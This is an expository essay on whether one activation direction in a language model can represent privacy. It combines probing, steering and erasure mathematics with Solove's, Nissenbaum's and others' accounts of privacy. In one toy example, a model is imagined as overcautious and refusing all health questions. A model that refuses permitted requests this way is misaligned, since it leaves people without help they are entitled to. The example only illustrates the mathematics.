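# Can a Single Activation Direction Represent a Many-Sided Norm Such as Privacy?

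## Activations, directions and three senses of "represent"

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it turns them back into text. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such models, largely by finding meaning in those lists. One of its most common methods is to collect examples of a concept, use them to compute a single direction in the space of these numbers, and then use that direction to detect the concept or change how strongly it shows in the output. This works well for simple contrasts such as male and female, or English and French. Privacy is a harder case. The legal scholar Daniel Solove counts sixteen distinct harms under the word, and it is far from obvious that one direction could stand for all of them.

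Suppose someone asks an office assistant built on a language model what illness a colleague has, and the answer is in an email the assistant can open. A researcher would like one number, computed before the model replies, that is high when an answer would violate privacy and low when it wouldn't. Ideally, the researcher could also raise that number to make the model more careful. Whether such a number exists depends on what the researcher needs it to do.

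### From activations to a score

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Two dimensions are enough to show how the tools work.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and requests differ in two properties: whether an answer would violate someone's privacy, and whether the request concerns health. Let the first property add (2, 0) to the activation and the second add (4, 4).

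| Request | Private? | Health? | Activation | First entry | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's diagnosis | yes | yes | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| A colleague's home address | yes | no | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Symptoms of diabetes | no | yes | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Opening hours of the town hall | no | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A direction is a vector w of length one. Projecting an activation h onto it gives a single score, w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ….

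The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract averages. The two private requests have the mean (4, 2). The other two, the contrast class (examples of "not the concept"), have the mean (2, 2). The difference vector is therefore (2, 0), its direction is (1, 0), and the score is the first entry. This score isn't very good, because it ranks the diabetes question (4) above the home address (2). AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The private request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

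A linear probe does better. It is a classifier that learns weights w and a threshold b from labelled examples and predicts "yes" when w · h + b is above zero. For a yes/no label, it has one set of weights and therefore exactly one direction. In the example, it would learn weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the contribution from health. With weights (1, −1), every private request scores 2, every other request scores 0, and AUROC is 1.

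*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the general form of this. If an activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by its own representation vector, then a good probe for one feature must be perpendicular to the representation vectors of the *other* features, but need not be parallel to that feature's own vector. So a concept can have two valid directions, one along which it enters the activation and one along which it is easiest to read off. Cosine similarity, u · v / (|u||v|), measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For (1, 0) and (1, −1) it is 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

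Two other methods start without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread most. For the four requests, that direction is within four degrees of the health vector because health moves the points furthest, so a researcher who took it for "privacy" would be measuring the topic. Some methods therefore apply PCA to differences between matched examples, which removes what the two members of a pair share. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where nearly all the x's are zero and the W's come from a learned dictionary that can hold millions of directions. Trained on enough requests like these four, it might recover (2, 0) and (4, 4) as separate dictionary entries.

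### Changing an activation

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector v to an activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. Adding (2, 0) to the diabetes question's activation gives (6, 4), which is the activation of the diagnosis request. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration of steering. Researchers at Anthropic found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. They fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

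Erasure removes the component of h along w, replacing h with h − (w · h)w. Erasing along (1, 0) sets the first entry to zero. The private requests become (0, 4) and (0, 0), and so do the other two, so the two pairs can no longer be told apart.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to straight lines in activation space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present, and calls it the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods.

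The idea owes much to work on word vectors from 2013, in which "queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man". The pattern was inconsistent even in this early work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. By the survey's count, two new papers used the phrase that year and 447 did in 2025.

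Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong reading of the slogan, that *all* features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak reading well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because a long list of linear features is poor evidence that no other kind exists. Other researchers have since found features that don't fit the strong reading. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, so that no single direction suffices; numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral in three models; and positions in a sequence, which an older kind of network stores in concentric shells.

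The strong form is therefore false as a universal claim. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature found to lack a direction can be treated as one the claim didn't cover. Neither form shows that privacy has a direction, since the strong form is false and the weak form applies only to some features, which may not include privacy.

Lee and colleagues propose giving up the general question. They argue that a claim is testable only for a named model, a named layer, a stated definition of the feature and a given dataset. Their best example is a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones in its activations reached 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations had represented the discs linearly all along, but as "mine" and "yours"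 rather than black and white. A failed probe for "violates privacy" might likewise mean only that the researcher defined the label in the wrong way.

The hypothesis also combines three different claims, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separated in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The subspace claim is that the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and all similar pairs point in the same direction. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can recover the value of the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, for example by making "queen" more likely than "king" without making a capital letter more likely. They tested the subspace claim on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, and it held for all except the relation between a thing and its parts.

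They also proved that the three claims fit together, given the right measure of angles. The condition matters because one can stretch the activation space at the last layer and adjust the output weights to compensate, which changes the angles between vectors but leaves the model's text exactly the same. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but stretching the second axis tenfold reduces it to 0.10. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Anyone who reports that the directions for surveillance and disclosure "nearly coincide" should explain how they measured the angle.

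This result applies to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues object that probes and steering tend to work best in the middle of the network. It also relies on pairs that differ in only one respect. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, note that many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, and extend the theory to cover them. Privacy seems to be one of these concepts. Contrasting the colleague's diagnosis with general medical questions will probably give a difference vector that reflects whether a particular person is mentioned. Contrasting it with a diagnosis that the colleague has asked the assistant to pass on may give a vector closer to the norm.

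### Reading, control and completeness

"Represent" can thus mean at least three things. A direction passes the *reading* test if scores along it separate the cases. It passes the *control* test if pushing activations along it changes the model's behaviour as intended. It passes the *completeness* test if it holds everything the model linearly encodes about the concept, so that once it is erased, no linear classifier can do better than guessing. A direction may represent privacy in one of these senses but not another.

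In the example of the four requests, suppose the model is overcautious and its later layers decline any request whose two entries have a high sum, including all health questions. The probe direction (1, −1) perfectly separates the private requests from the others. But a push along it raises the first entry by as much as it lowers the second, so neither the sum nor the model's behaviour changes. The direction is also incomplete, because erasing it moves the private requests to (5, 5) and (1, 1) and the others to (4, 4) and (0, 0), and the averages still differ. The difference direction (1, 0) separates the requests less well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a push along it does change the sum, and erasing it removes every trace of the distinction.

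Something like this happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models, defined by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference vector, Σ describes how the examples spread within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much of that spread to ignore. A very large λ gives the difference vector, while a small one gives something like a probe. Because any strong enough push changes a model's output, the comparison used pushes with equal side effects, measured by how much each disturbed next-word predictions on neutral sentences. The best directions for reading a concept reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference vector. For truthfulness, those same directions steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference vector. For sentiment, the best reading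 direction steered about as well as the difference vector. The gap between reading and control therefore varies with the concept, and its size can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

Adding a vector can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B handles questions about invented places and people. A probe told invented from real with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, but adding the difference vector made the model refuse less and fabricate more. In the same model, a single direction could both detect and control whether the model wraps its JSON (a plain data format) in code marks. Projection on it separated the two styles, and adding it removed the marks every time. A norm such as privacy seems unlikely to behave like a formatting habit, though that is a guess from two cases.

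Part of the explanation may be that the later layers respond to only some directions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four model families and found that the output is sensitive to movement along only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the space, and that these directions change with the context. Probe directions often lie outside this sensitive part. When the researchers confined probes to it, median steering improved by 17–118% across models, while detection fell by about 3%. For concepts at the level of behaviour, including *safety*, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, in which the directions follow the probabilities that the model assigns to its own possible answers. Where the researcher's labels conflict with those probabilities, the effects can reverse, which could apply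 to a label such as "violates privacy".

Completeness has the tidiest theory. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes the underlying hypothesis that some subspace (all the points reachable by combining a given set of directions) contains all the information about a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that erasure succeeds against linear classifiers if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Their method achieves this with the smallest possible change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the method never has to remove more than one direction for a yes/no label.

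The guarantee covers only average error, so scores can still rank private cases above others more often than chance. If three private cases score 1, 1 and −2 and three others all score 0, the means are equal, but AUROC is still 0.67. The guarantee also covers only the label that the researcher supplied. One direction is provably enough for a yes-or-no label such as "violates privacy". If the label instead distinguishes a leaked diagnosis from a secretly tracked phone, the class means may differ along several directions, and erasing the one that separates "private" from "not private" can leave those distinctions in place.

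## How legal scholars and philosophers divide privacy

American legal scholars have long debated whether a leaked diagnosis and a secretly tracked phone are two cases of the same thing. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis opened the debate in 1890 with *The Right to Privacy*. Since then, scholars have variously counted one interest, four interests, sixteen harms, or no separate interest at all. A researcher who computes a direction for privacy takes a side, knowingly or not, because someone first has to sort the examples into violations and a contrast class.

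### Six definitions and their counterexamples

Solove (2002), in *Conceptualizing Privacy*, sorted a century of definitions under six headings. He argued that most of the definitions came from looking for a feature that every private matter has and nothing else has. Such a definition is too broad if it covers things that nobody would call private, and too narrow if it misses things that people plainly do call private. Drawing partly on earlier critics, Solove found that every account was too broad or too narrow, and often both.

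| Privacy is ... | Too broad, because it covers | Too narrow, because it misses |
|---|---|---|
| the right to be let alone | a punch in the nose | claims that the state should step in against other people |
| limited access to the self | being stranded on a desert island | harassment, and state control over decisions about one's body (in the most careful version) |
| secrecy | secret military plans | debts, reading habits and purchases that some people know about |
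| control over personal information | ordinary contact, such as being seen and heard by others | decisions about one's body; being forced to listen to propaganda |
| protection of personhood | having to beg in order to survive | much of what companies do, since these theories usually concern the state |
| intimacy | buying someone a present out of love | bank records, and the files of police and credit agencies |

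The secrecy account has influenced court decisions. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in rubbish bags left at the kerb, because animals, children and snoops can get at them. On this view, a fact stops being private as soon as outsiders could learn it. But people often share information with some people and not others. An employee who complains about the boss to a coworker hasn't agreed to let the boss hear it.

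The control account handles that example well, which is one reason it has had so many supporters. In 1967, Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. The employee chose one listener, and a coworker who passes the complaint on overrides that choice. Control also explains why consent matters so much, and why a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor hasn't lost any privacy. The account has more trouble with facts that concern two people. Solove describes a history of Black migration from the American South that told the life story of Ruby Lee Daniels, including the drinking of her former husband, Luther Haynes. Haynes sued the author and publisher, and lost. Daniels and Haynes both had a claim to control these facts, and the control account doesn't determine whose claim should win.

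Ruth Gavison's version of limited access (1980) is probably the most careful of the unified accounts. She holds that people lose privacy to the extent that others know about them, can physically get near them, or pay attention to them. She wanted a neutral concept that would let us say how much privacy someone has lost before deciding whether anyone did wrong. Solove objects that her account leaves out harassment, nuisance and government interference in family life, which Gavison knew and accepted.

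Her answer shows that the "too narrow" objection depends on assuming that a definition should match what people call privacy. A reformer can reply that people use the word for things that don't belong together, and that a good definition should correct that usage. Solove can point to the poor record of past attempts, but that doesn't prove that the next one will fail. He acknowledged in 2002 that not every search for a common denominator is doomed, though by 2026 he was calling the whole approach "doomed".

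Solove's alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what all games have in common. Board games share some features with card games, and card games share others with ball games, but no single feature is common to all of them. Wittgenstein compared this to the way family members resemble one another in build, eye colour or gait, an idea that psychologists later studied in experiments. Solove describes privacy as a web of connected parts with no hub.

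### One interest, four, or none

Some lawyers had already given up on a hub. In 1960 William Prosser reviewed more than 300 privacy cases and found four separate torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue):

- intruding on someone's seclusion or private affairs
- publicly disclosing embarrassing private facts
- publicity that puts someone in a false light
- using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage

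Prosser thought the four privacy torts protected four different interests, which had almost nothing in common except the name. His list makes this plausible. Planting a hidden microphone is an intrusion even if nobody publishes what it records, whereas false light requires publicity. An advertiser can use a stranger's face without revealing anything about her.

Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 that Prosser had mistaken four methods for four injuries. Stabbing and poisoning, similarly, are different methods of murder. For Bloustein, all four torts were affronts to human dignity because each demeans a person's individuality. His account explains why courts treat both using someone's face in an advertisement without permission and bugging their bedroom as invasions of privacy, a grouping that Prosser's list leaves unexplained. It also covers newer cases such as sexual deepfakes, which reveal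 no secret because the events they show never happened, but which turn a person into entertainment against their will.

But dignity covers more than privacy. Gavison pointed out that having to beg is an affront to dignity and involves no loss of privacy. So even if Bloustein was right that the four torts share something, many wrongs outside privacy may share it too. A direction computed from his four kinds of case could represent humiliation, or wrongdoing in general, unless the contrast class contained humiliations that have nothing to do with privacy.

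Judith Jarvis Thomson (1975) went further than Prosser and argued that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights. As Solove summarises her view, the cluster includes rights not to be looked at or listened to, which resemble property rights. Her argument is strongest when one considers each case separately. An owner's rights over a house explain why it is wrong for the police to point a heat sensor at it, and speakers' right not to be listened to explains why it is wrong to record their conversation secretly. If every case has an explanation of this kind, the word "privacy" is a convenient label for a group of rights and explains nothing itself.

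Solove replies that Thomson assumes which right explains the other. Perhaps people have a right not to be listened to *because* they have a right to privacy. Cases about compiled information also look difficult for her view. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled on journalists' request for a criminal record that the FBI had compiled. The separate entries had been public at some point, so it's hard to say that anyone had a right that they not be looked at. The Court still held that releasing the compiled record would invade privacy. Thomson's defender could add a right against compilation to the cluster, but the only evident reason to add it is that compilation seems to violate privacy.

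### Sixteen harms in four groups

Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) lists activities that cause privacy problems rather than asking what the word means. It relies mostly on law as evidence of what societies have recognised as harmful. Three of its four groups follow information from collection through processing to dissemination. The fourth, invasion, needn't involve information. The examples below come from a chart by Enterprivacy Consulting Group based on Solove's article.

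| Group | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance | A website records how a visitor moves the cursor |
| | Interrogation | A job interviewer asks whether the applicant is married |
| Processing | Aggregation | A credit bureau combines payment records from many lenders |
| | Identification | A researcher links medical files to a state governor by birth date, zip code and gender |
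| | Insecurity | A shop's website shows another customer's purchases to anyone who changes a number in the address |
| | Secondary use | The US government uses census data to find and intern people of Japanese descent |
| | Exclusion | A company secretly uses callers' histories to reorder the phone queue |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality | A doctor tells friends about a patient on social media |
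| | Disclosure | A government agency reveals someone's address to a stalker |
| | Exposure | A shop makes a customer undress and so reveals a colostomy bag |
| | Increased accessibility | A court puts unredacted records online in searchable form |
| | Blackmail | A dating site for adulterers charges customers to delete their accounts |
| | Appropriation | A social network uses customers' pictures in advertisements |
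| | Distortion | A lender reports a paid bill as unpaid |
| Invasion | Intrusion | A phone game sends players onto private residential land |
| | Decisional interference | A payment company declines purchases of contraceptives |

One can test the claim that these have no common core by looking for counterexamples to each candidate. Surveillance and aggregation are counterexamples to the idea that in every violation somebody learns a secret. People who know they are being watched may stop reading or saying certain things even if the watcher learns nothing of interest. For aggregation, Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, cites the FBI case and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in a long record of a person's movements, even though those movements were in public.

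Privacy can be violated without anyone learning something true, as in what Solove calls distortion. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged people as potential terrorists, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that those whose files had not yet gone to anyone else could not sue. Solove thinks the Court missed a real harm, because errors in a file can keep people from getting loans and jobs, and the label alone is reason for distress. But the case fits his own scheme imperfectly, since he classes distortion as a kind of dissemination and nobody had disseminated these files.

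Privacy harms can also occur without any information moving. The customers of the insecure shop are worse off even before a stranger looks up their purchases. Someone who pays a blackmailer is harmed by the threat, even though the secret is kept. Decisional interference differs even more from the other cases. It is included because of constitutional decisions such as *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), which struck down a ban on contraceptives for married couples. Critics including the philosopher Michael Sandel say that such decisions confuse privacy with autonomy. The philosopher Judith DeCew answers that the two can overlap. If Sandel is right, a researcher who includes decisional interference in a privacy dataset is adding examples of a different concept.

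The boundaries between the sixteen are also less firm than they appear in the table. Bartow (2006), in *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law*, complained that Solove drew them arbitrarily. In his account, surveillance and interrogation lead to much the same self-censorship, and identity theft falls under both insecurity and secondary use. She was also unconvinced by his distinction between disclosure and breach of confidentiality. She thought the scheme had "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies", meaning that it didn't vividly show how privacy violations damage lives.

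Her complaint about overlap matters more here. Solove accepts that a case can have several labels. He treats deceptive deepfakes as both distortion and appropriation, while a deepfake with a clear disclaimer may be only appropriation. He also says he wouldn't propose the same taxonomy today, and would probably add some problems and split others. So we shouldn't expect to find exactly sixteen directions in a model. Two facets that cause the same harm might well share a direction, and a single facet could need two.

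### Can the taxonomy keep anything out?

The most serious recent challenge to Solove is *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), by the legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo. They begin with events that scholars now discuss as privacy problems: a police drone looks through an apartment window, Facebook withholds advertisements for financial services from older users and women, and a family in a largely Asian American neighbourhood has to pay more for test preparation. They then describe TikTok users sharing a fake screenshot of a CNN headline about climate change, an example that would seem out of place at a privacy conference. Angel and Calo say that nobody in the field can explain why.

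Angel and Calo argue that the taxonomy's only criterion for membership is social recognition. A harm becomes a privacy harm when courts, officials and established scholars talk about it as one, which gives those people a great deal of power and means that a newly noticed harm doesn't count until they discuss it. Angel and Calo also think the taxonomy's breadth causes practical problems. The Federal Trade Commission may be the right agency for misuse of personal information, while the civil rights lawyers at the Department of Justice know more about discrimination, and calling both problems "privacy" hides the difference. A sceptical court might also take discrimination less seriously if it is called a privacy problem.

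A broad definition of privacy also creates conflicts within the concept. For example, checking an algorithm for racial bias may require more personal data. If fairness counts as part of privacy, the check both protects privacy and intrudes on it.

Solove replies that a concept can have boundaries even if they are blurred, just as orange and violet differ although nobody can say where one ends in a rainbow. New problems come under privacy by analogy with existing ones, much as judges extend a precedent to similar cases, and anybody can argue for or against a particular analogy. He welcomes the field's work on manipulative design because legislatures have since added rules against it to privacy laws. Moving fairness out of privacy wouldn't make the bias check easier to judge, because the two values would still conflict under different names.

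Most of Solove's reply concerns the consequences of defining privacy narrowly or broadly. Narrow definitions have repeatedly left people without protection, as in the rubbish-bag case. California's consumer privacy law concentrates on the sale and sharing of data, so it misses harms from data that a company collects and keeps for itself. Solove says he can't think of a case where a broad definition led to less protection, and that Angel and Calo don't supply one. This is a fair challenge, although someone looking for evidence for his own side is bound to find more of it.

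He then criticizes Angel and Calo's definition, which requires an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless. Suppose a man posts his former wife's most embarrassing secrets online. He learned them as her husband, when the two knew roughly as much about each other, so it is doubtful that the definition covers this clear privacy violation. If "observation" includes anything one can do with data, the definition is at least as broad as the taxonomy. If it means only watching, the definition leaves out disclosure, which is how Jeffrey Bellin, another critic of Solove, defines privacy. One could combine the two as "observation or disclosure", but the definition would then start to become a list of privacy violations.

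The proposed definition fails, but the original complaint may still be right. Solove could answer the question about the fake headline by saying that it resembles a deepfake, since both are fabricated and mislead people, but that it doesn't misrepresent a particular person. That difference seems to be the right reason to leave the headline out, but it can't be derived from resemblance. Someone had to decide that being about a particular person matters more than being fabricated, and the taxonomy contains no rule for such decisions. "It is about a particular person" wouldn't work as a definition either, because it applies equally to a punch in the nose.

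Solove can accept this because he treats "privacy" as an umbrella term and thinks the main task is deciding what to do about specific problems such as surveillance or blackmail. A judge can take the same approach, but a researcher using yes/no labels must count the Facebook case as a violation, put it in the contrast class, or leave it out of the dataset. Angel and Calo's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to a "privacy direction" than to privacy law.

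### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different way to decide such cases. In her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), people share information within social contexts such as medicine, work, friendship and banking, and each context has norms about who may tell what to whom. A flow of information violates privacy if and only if it breaches these norms.

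To check a flow against a norm, one has to specify five parameters:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or under a court order

Anna, the colleague with the illness, emails her diagnosis to a personnel officer to arrange sick leave. The officer then tells a curious coworker the diagnosis without asking Anna. Most people would call this a violation. Each of the other rows changes one parameter of this flow of information.

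| Flow | Parameter changed | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer tells the coworker Anna's diagnosis without asking her | none | no |
| The officer tells the coworker what George III probably suffered from, without asking him | data subject | yes |
| Anna's husband tells the coworker her diagnosis without asking her, when the coworker rings to see how she is | sender | usually |
| Anna collapses, and the officer tells the ambulance crew her diagnosis without asking her | recipient | yes |
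| The officer tells the coworker, without asking Anna, that she is away until March | information type | usually |
| The officer tells the coworker Anna's diagnosis because she asked him to | transmission principle | yes |

Any one of the five changes is enough to make the flow acceptable, so the violation depends on the combination of values, and no single value is wrong in itself. A coworker can be an acceptable recipient, a diagnosis can be an acceptable type of information to share, and even "without asking her" is fine when the ambulance is there.

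Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are right unless a different practice would better serve moral and political values and the purposes of the context. So in an office where everybody gossips about everybody's health, the officer's remark might follow local custom and still be wrong. People may give Anna's employer medical details so that it can arrange leave, for instance, and gossip makes them less willing to do so.

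This second step requires a lot of judgement, and so does the choice of context. Anna's email is both a medical matter and a workplace matter, and the norms of the two might conflict. New technology makes these judgements harder. A software assistant that can read the whole office's mail is an unfamiliar kind of sender, and people haven't had long to settle what it may pass on.

Contextual integrity is also too narrow by Solove's standard. It is a theory of information flows, so it hardly applies to the game that sends strangers into someone's garden or the payment company that blocks contraceptives. For the insecure shop, we can use it to criticise the flow once a stranger looks at the purchases, but the harm began earlier.

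However, all the violations it covers have something in common, since each breaches a norm. How much this unifies them is debatable. Theft and speeding are both illegal, and a lawyer can give a yes-or-no answer about either, but the two acts have little else in common. Privacy violations could be similar, all receiving the same verdict but for many different reasons.

### Kinds of violation and inputs to a test

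Solove and Nissenbaum both divide privacy into parts, and researchers have built datasets on both theories, but the parts are of different types. Solove's parts are kinds of violation. He would probably describe what the officer did to Anna as a breach of confidentiality, and perhaps as disclosure too. Nissenbaum's five parameters describe a flow of information before anyone decides whether it was wrong, and every flow has all five, including harmless ones.

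Solove describes each facet as a problem that other interests can outweigh. A camera in a bank vault is surveillance, for example, but few people object to it. Surveillance is therefore not always wrong, and a probe trained on a dataset that labels every mention of a camera as a violation will learn to detect cameras rather than violations.

This difference affects what researchers can conclude from a set of directions. If a researcher computed directions for surveillance, distortion and insecurity, using violations of each kind and well-matched harmless cases, and found that the three had no shared component, that would be direct evidence against a single direction for privacy violations in that model. If the researcher instead computed directions for Nissenbaum's five parameters and found them all perpendicular to one another, that would be very little evidence about whether the verdict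 has a direction of its own. Similarly, a bank can consider an applicant's income, debts and savings as three separate facts and still make a single yes-or-no decision.

A direction for one parameter can't replace a direction for the verdict, either. In the table about Anna, a score that tracked only the recipient would rank the violation above the ambulance case and tie it with the other four. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.6, as it is for a score that tracks any other single parameter. A score that added up all five parameters would separate the violation from every other row, but the table makes this easy because it has only one violation and each other row changes only one parameter. Real norms also contain exceptions, and exceptions to those, so a simple sum may not be enough.

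## What theories of concepts predict about geometry

Psychologists have used fruit, faces and simple shapes to study when a weighted sum of features is enough to sort things into categories. In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) call two categories linearly separable if "a weighted, additive combination of component information" can sort them perfectly. A linear probe also takes a weighted sum, but its inputs are numbers the model has computed rather than features anyone can notice, such as colour or size. For now, suppose that an activation lists noticeable features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

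### Definitions

In the classical theory of concepts, something belongs to a concept if it has every feature in the definition. A bachelor, for example, is adult, male and unmarried. If each feature has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5, only someone with all three features passes. An either-or definition works with a lower threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would pick out privacy violations if they were all the acts that involve observation or disclosure. A feature that must be absent gets a negative weight.

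So if privacy had a simple definition of this kind, one direction would be enough to detect violations. One direction could still be enough even if privacy has no such definition.

### Having enough of the features

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) turned Wittgenstein's remarks on games into something they could count. They describe a category with members AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter is a feature. Each member shares a letter with at least one other, but no letter appears in all four.

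To find out whether ordinary categories look like this, they asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and weapons. In four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared attributes mostly failed to define their categories. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread.

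Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and measured each member's family resemblance as a weighted sum of its attributes. Members with high totals tended to be those that people had rated as good examples of the category. For furniture, people rated chairs highest and telephones lowest.

Suppose, unrealistically, that an act violates privacy if it has at least two of three features: the person affected hasn't agreed to it, it concerns something intimate, and it spreads information widely.

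| Act | No consent | Intimate | Widely spread | Sum | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| A stranger posts someone's home address online | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| A clinic publishes the records of patients who clicked "I agree" without reading | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| A shop's camera films a customer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
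| A patient describes her symptoms to a doctor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| An author prints her birthplace on a book jacket | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The three violations have no feature in common, and each feature also appears in a harmless act. Yet a threshold of 1.5 on the sum of the features separates the two groups perfectly, so a probe can use the single direction (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the groups' averages gives the same direction, because the violations average 2/3 on every feature and the harmless acts average 1/3, a difference of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Solove's claim that privacy has no common core is therefore compatible with a single direction.

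This assumes that membership depends on having *enough* features, which Wittgenstein never said. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, points out that Wittgenstein's argument shows only that people can agree on how to use a word without a definition. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, describes several readings of the passage. On one, we use the same word because of overlapping similarities, while on another, concepts grew historically as people extended them to cases that were similar in some way. The historical reading fits Solove's account of how new problems come under privacy by analogy with old ones. But it doesn't give us a set of weights, since a series of analogies could extend a concept to almost anything.

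It is also unclear how far results about fruit and furniture apply to privacy. Verheyen, Stukken and colleagues (2011), in *The generalized polymorphous concept account of graded structure in abstract categories*, note that shared features explain what counts as a good example in some abstract categories better than in others.

### Prototypes and the difference vector

Prototype theory replaces the checklist with a typical member. People form an impression of the average violation and the average harmless act, and assign a new case to whichever is closer. Let p be the prototype of a violation, q the prototype of a harmless act and x the new case. Then x counts as a violation if

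|x − p|² < |x − q|².

Expanding both sides, the term |x|² cancels, and what remains is

2(p − q) · x > |p|² − |q|².

This is a weighted sum with a threshold, and the weights are proportional to p − q. If each prototype is the average of its examples, p − q is the difference vector. So a researcher who scores privacy cases along a difference vector, with the threshold halfway between the two averages, is using a prototype theory of privacy.

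Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, showed that several rival theories reduce to the same kind of sum when features are either present or absent. In one theory, people learn how strongly each feature predicts the category and add up the evidence. In another, they compare a new case with all the old ones and choose the category whose members are closest on average. The theories differ on what people remember, but they all imply that one direction is enough to represent a category.

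### When the combination matters

Barring consent or unusual circumstances, a person's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not her employer, while her salary may go to her employer but not her doctor. Suppose we try to detect violations by adding a weight for the type of information to a weight for the recipient.

| Flow | Score | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis to doctor | a + c | no |
| Diagnosis to employer | a + d | yes |
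| Salary to doctor | b + c | yes |
| Salary to employer | b + d | no |

Both violations must score above the threshold t, so together they must score more than 2t. The two permitted flows must together score no more than 2t. But both totals are a + b + c + d, so no choice of weights can separate the violations from the permitted flows, and AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. The average violation and the average permitted flow are also identical, so the difference vector is zero.

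In each of these violations, the information doesn't match the recipient's role. This mismatch is necessary and sufficient for a violation, so it is the common core that the classical theory requires, but no direction over information type and recipient captures it. A common core is therefore neither necessary for a concept to have a direction, as the two-out-of-three example shows, nor sufficient, as this example shows.

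Family resemblance categories can have the same problem. If AB and CD belong to a category while AC and BD don't, no weighted sum of the letters can separate members from nonmembers, because the two members together contain the same four letters as the two nonmembers. A weighted sum can represent a category that requires any two of a set of features, but it may fail when the category requires particular combinations.

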